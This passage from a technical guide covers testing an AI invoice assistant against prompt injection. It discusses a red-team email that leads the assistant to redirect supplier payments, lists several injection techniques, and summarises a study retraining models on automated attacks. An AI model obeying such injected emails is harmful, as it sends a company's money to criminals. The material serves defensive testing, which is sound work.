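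According to ITPro, OpenAI trains each new version against its best automated attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently work. This uses training time efficiently, but a new version could become vulnerable again to an attack that had stopped working, so the company would also need to replay old attacks. OpenAI doesn't expect the cycle to end, since it has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

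### Two tests for the register

The team writes two tests, because a direct test of the register service can't show whether the rest of the application uses it correctly.

| | Direct test | Email test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | An unverified change, sent straight to the register service | The red team's email, sent from an outside account |
| Parts involved | The register and payment services | The complete application |
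| Runs | 1 | 14 |
| Pass criterion | The verified account stays the same, and the next payment goes to it | The same, in every run |

In the email test, a simulated employee asks the assistant to pay a genuine invoice for 900 euros after the email has arrived. Code then compares the register and the payment records with their expected contents. Neither test relies on the assistant's reply.

A register service that rejected every change would pass both tests, so the team adds a test of normal use in which a clerk confirms a genuine change and the next payment must reach the new account. In the email test, the team also logs how often the model requests the forbidden change. The corrected service blocks these requests, so without the log nobody would notice if a new model made them more often.

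Before saving the email as a test case, the team shortens it to make it easier to see why the attack works. A tester removes one part at a time, such as the greeting, the logo or the reason for the change, and sends the shorter version repeatedly. If the success rate stays about the same, the tester leaves that part out. This comparison is imprecise with few runs. For example, a fall from 10 to 6 successes in 50 runs could easily be due to chance, so the team also keeps the original email.

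Variants of the direct test cover other ways to change a supplier's account. The tester tries to change it through a bulk import, to delete the supplier and create it again with a new account, and to confirm a change with the assistant's own credentials. A fix that blocks only the ordinary update command would fail some of these tests.

Next, the team runs both tests on the old version, where they should fail. If the email test passes there, it may be unable to detect the weakness, perhaps because the test mail server never delivered the email. A pass on the corrected version is evidence that the fix works only if the same test failed on the old version.

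The team also updates the threat model, adding a flow from the clerk to the register in the diagram. In the record for T1 and S3, they replace the assumption "the register is correct" with "only a clerk can change a verified account", which the direct test can check.

### Variants and techniques

An attacker may not use the red team's wording, so the email test also needs variants that use different injection techniques. *AutoPI* measures coverage by the number of distinct techniques an attacker can make work, ignoring differences in task and context.

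*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when developers retrain a model on many similar attacks. The researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33 per cent of the tasks and collected 4,282 successful attacks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent and collected 7,132.

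The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three new attacks. One was static, and the other two were adaptive and could make about 250 attempts at each task. Under the most successful attack, the copy trained on 7,132 attacks carried out the attacker's instruction in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the copy trained on 4,282.

They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. They also built their own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red, which is rewarded for finding new techniques. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most successful attack worked.

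| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised training | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PIPETTE-Red produced the largest collection of attacks for both models (8,299 for Qwen3-4B) and the most resistant models in all four rows, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. He and colleagues think that the other two tools kept reusing a few techniques, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete. Both tools have mechanisms meant to encourage variety, but these respond to the text rather than the technique. RL-Hammer's developers had found that the tool could satisfy its variety mechanism by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

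PIPETTE-Red groups attacks by technique because two emails with different account numbers and amounts can use the same trick. A language model explains how each attack diverts the agent, without mentioning the particular task, and a program breaks the explanations down into 32 recurring components. Another language model judges how well the known components explain a new attack, and PIPETTE-Red earns a larger reward when they explain it poorly.

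The evidence is limited. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four rows, but by only one or two tasks in two of them. Even for 19 against 11, the approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from −1 to 41 percentage points if the two sets of results were independent. Both copies faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are stress-test results, not estimates for ordinary tasks. They haven't checked the language model's judgements of coverage against human ones, and they don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

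The study concerns training, but grouping by technique makes sense for regression tests too. For the invoice assistant, the team might group its emails by whether they:

- present the change as routine;
- claim that the finance department has already approved it;
- disguise it as an item on a task list;
- put it in an attachment;
- spread it over two emails.

Testing five emails in each group would probably reveal more than testing 25 in one. The same reasoning applies to buying an agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that customers ask how many distinct techniques a vendor tested, not how many attacks succeeded.

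### How many runs a test needs

If a returning weakness shows itself in a share r of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − r)^n. To catch it with 95 per cent probability, the team needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent:

```
(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)
```

Both logarithms are negative, so the result is positive, and the team rounds it up.

| Share of runs that show the weakness | Runs needed |
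| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The email that worked in 10 of 50 runs therefore needs 14 runs. But that 20 per cent rate is only an estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 11 per cent, which would require 26 runs. The weakness might also return in a milder form, and if it appeared in only 5 per cent of runs, 14 runs would catch it about half the time.

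The rate depends on both the model and the register service. Suppose the company switches to a model that follows the email in 1 per cent of runs, and a developer then accidentally disables the verification of register changes. The email test would need 299 runs to catch this reliably, while the direct test would still need only one because it doesn't involve the model.

Repeated runs can be expensive. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if a complex agent used $5 to $15 of model time per run. His own 7,605 experimental runs cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents each. A team should measure the cost of its own runs before deciding it can't afford them.

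A sequential test can save runs because the team checks the results after each one and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. For example, the team may want to detect a fall in the pass rate from 90 to 80 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 10 per cent risk of missing the fall. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100, while a sequential test needs about 54 on average.

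### False alarms

A test can also fail when the application is sound. The mail server may respond too slowly, an earlier test may have left data behind, or a language model acting as a judge may misread a reply. Suppose the suite has 300 cases and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing for such a reason. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

```
1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 0.78
```

About four out of five runs of the suite would report a failure even if nothing were wrong, and developers would soon stop taking failures seriously. Reducing that to 5 per cent of runs would require a false-failure rate below about 0.02 per cent for each case.

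When a run fails, the team should look at the evidence from that run before repeating it. If the verified account changed, the failure is real, however many later runs pass. Repeating the run and accepting a pass works when a slow mail server caused the failure, but not when an attack succeeds only sometimes. If the attack succeeds in 20 per cent of runs, a single repeat would pass 80 per cent of the time with the weakness still there.

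Runs that end without a result should be recorded separately from passes and failures. *ARIA* (2026) describes an AI agent that tests car infotainment systems. In a trial, the agent ran six scenarios five times each. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error, such as too many retries, rather than from conflicting verdicts. The team with the invoice assistant should repeat such runs and must not count them as passes, because a run in which the email never reached the model has not tested the safeguard.

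Developers can look for unreliable tests by running each one many times on an unchanged system. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) used 30 repetitions, similar to the practice at the software company SAP. This finds the tests that fail most often, but a test that wrongly fails 0.5 per cent of the time has only a 14 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30 runs.

### Deciding whether to release

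Zhou recommends that organisations define in advance which results block a release, which call for further review and which start an incident response. The framework gives no thresholds, so each organisation has to set its own. The invoice assistant might use the following thresholds.

| Result | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| An account changes without a clerk's confirmation, or money reaches the wrong account | One failure blocks the release |
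| An email reaches an unlisted recipient, or the search returns a forbidden invoice | One failure blocks the release |
| S1 flags fewer malicious emails | Block if the rate is below the agreed minimum |
| The model requests forbidden changes more often | Review if the increase exceeds an agreed limit |
| The assistant completes fewer legitimate tasks | Block if the rate is below the agreed minimum |
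| A test ends without a result | Repeat it before deciding |

The top two rows cover rules that code should enforce every time. The rates in the next three rows vary by chance, so they need a threshold. The list should include legitimate tasks because a fix can make the system much worse at them. When He and colleagues retrained Llama-8B on the attacks from RL-Hammer and PISmith, the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 40 per cent to between 15 and 30 per cent.

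Bhardwaj proposes three verdicts for tests with a threshold. The system passes if the whole confidence interval lies at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. By this rule, the earlier test of S1 was inconclusive. S1 flagged exactly the required 90 per cent of malicious emails (180 of 200), but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 85 to 93 per cent, so the team shouldn't record a pass. It can test S1 on more emails, lower the claim to 85 per cent or improve the classifier.

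When comparing versions, Bhardwaj requires a fall to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter, because with thousands of runs even a trivial difference can be significant. He also requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows, because some differences will look significant by chance. This reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real fall.

#### Accepting residual risk

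Some risk remains after the register fix. A busy clerk might confirm a change without phoning, or a criminal inside the supplier's company might answer the call. For T1, the head of finance is a good choice to decide whether to accept this risk, since that department would bear the loss and could pay for a second clerk. T2 also exposes suppliers' confidential data, so the head of finance shouldn't accept that risk without involving the company's legal or data protection staff. The developers shouldn't make these decisions because they want to release their work, and the testers shouldn't because the money isn't theirs.

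Zhou likewise wants developers, independent validators and domain experts to have separate responsibilities, an arrangement banks already use for their financial models. The written decision should state the remaining risk, the measured rates, who accepted the risk, when the decision expires and which changes would reopen it. The manager can't use the decision to excuse a failed direct test, because the company has ruled out all payments to unverified accounts.

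### When to run the tests again

Zhou's framework reruns a fixed regression suite whenever the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or a large part of the document collection changes. The invoice assistant also acts through tools, so changes to tools or permissions should trigger a rerun too.

| Change | Example | What to run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The provider releases a new version | All email tests and legitimate tasks |
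| Prompt | A developer rewrites the rule about emails | All email tests and legitimate tasks |
| Tool | The assistant can now issue credit notes | The whole suite, with new cases for the tool |
| Permission | The assistant's account gains access to a second register | Direct tests of every service the account can reach |
| Data source | The archive takes in invoices from an acquired company | Search tests for T3, and injections inside retrieved invoices |

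Zhou suggests that a new model provider might call for the full suite and another red-team exercise, while a minor change to the prompt might need only part of the suite. This saves money, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. According to the framework itself, small changes to a template can alter the output considerably. A safer rule is to choose tests based on which safeguards the change could affect. The direct tests are quick enough to run after every change.

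A provider may replace a model without notice. Bhardwaj imagines a support agent that sends 93 per cent of requests to the right department on Monday and, because of such a change, 71 per cent on Wednesday. A company can ask for a fixed model version where the provider offers one. It can also run a small part of the test suite every night, even if its own developers have changed nothing.

### Incidents as a source of tests

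Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should treat security incidents in these applications as expected events and keep logs that let investigators reconstruct them. The register fix makes some attacks easier to notice, because a clerk who phones a supplier about a new account may learn that the supplier never asked for one. Investigators can then use the log to trace the unverified change to the model's request, and that request to the email in the prompt.

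The team may first need to contain the problem, for example by switching off the register tool for a day. It then follows the same steps as for a red-team finding. Real emails contain confidential data, so a tester replaces the names, amounts and account numbers with invented ones and checks that the problem still occurs. Zhou advises masking sensitive content in logs too, while keeping enough detail about prompts, model versions and outputs for an investigation.

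Incidents without an attacker also provide test cases. If the model invents an account number and the payment service refuses it, nobody loses money, but the team can still save the request and test whether later versions repeat the mistake. Zhou also recommends monitoring user feedback, refusals and the kinds of questions people ask. If employees start to use the assistant for travel expenses, the suite needs cases for travel expense questions.

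Production logs can't replace exploit testing, because an attack that nobody notices never becomes a test case. A month with no detected attacks might mean that nobody attacked or that the monitoring missed the attacks.

### Overfitting and stale tests

Developers who see every test case can fix those cases without fixing the underlying weakness. The easiest way to make S1 pass would be to train it on the six emails that got through. To detect this, a tester holds back some variants and runs them only when the developers believe they have finished.

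The tester should split the emails by technique. Suppose the tester has 50 emails, ten for each of the five techniques listed earlier, and gives the developers the emails for three of them. After the developers improve S1, it misses 1 of the 30 emails they have seen and 9 of the 20 held back. These illustrative figures suggest that the improvements work mainly on the three techniques the developers saw. A random split would have put all five techniques in both groups and made S1 look much better than it was.

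He and colleagues made a similar separation by training their models on one benchmark and testing them on another with different tasks. The test tasks were still partly familiar, because both benchmarks include tools for email and banking and some of their attacks have similar goals. If developers keep adjusting the classifier until it passes the held-back cases, they have in effect trained it on those cases, and the tester needs new ones.

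The register fix can't overfit to the wording of emails, because the service never reads them.

Tests can also become stale. A new model may ignore the red team's old emails, so the email test passes even if the register service no longer works. To check for this, the team can occasionally turn off verification of register changes in a test copy and run the email test there. If the account never changes, the testers have to find emails that work on the new model, or replace the model with a script as before.

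Automated attack tools can help renew the suite. *REPRO* (2026) describes one that stores successful attacks by category and replays them against later versions. Developers can also run a new search after each model update or prompt change, which takes a median of 24 queries per harmful behaviour. The new attacks should go into a separate, growing set. If the team constantly replaced cases in the main suite, it couldn't tell whether a better score came from a safer application or from easier tests.

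A fix can also create weaknesses that no old case covers. He et al. ran only one round of attack and retraining, and they point out that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the retrained model. New features can also create weaknesses that the old cases miss. When the invoice assistant gets its tool for credit notes, all 300 existing cases may pass because none includes a request for a credit note. Before writing new cases, the team has to return to the threat model and work out what an email could make the assistant do with the new tool.
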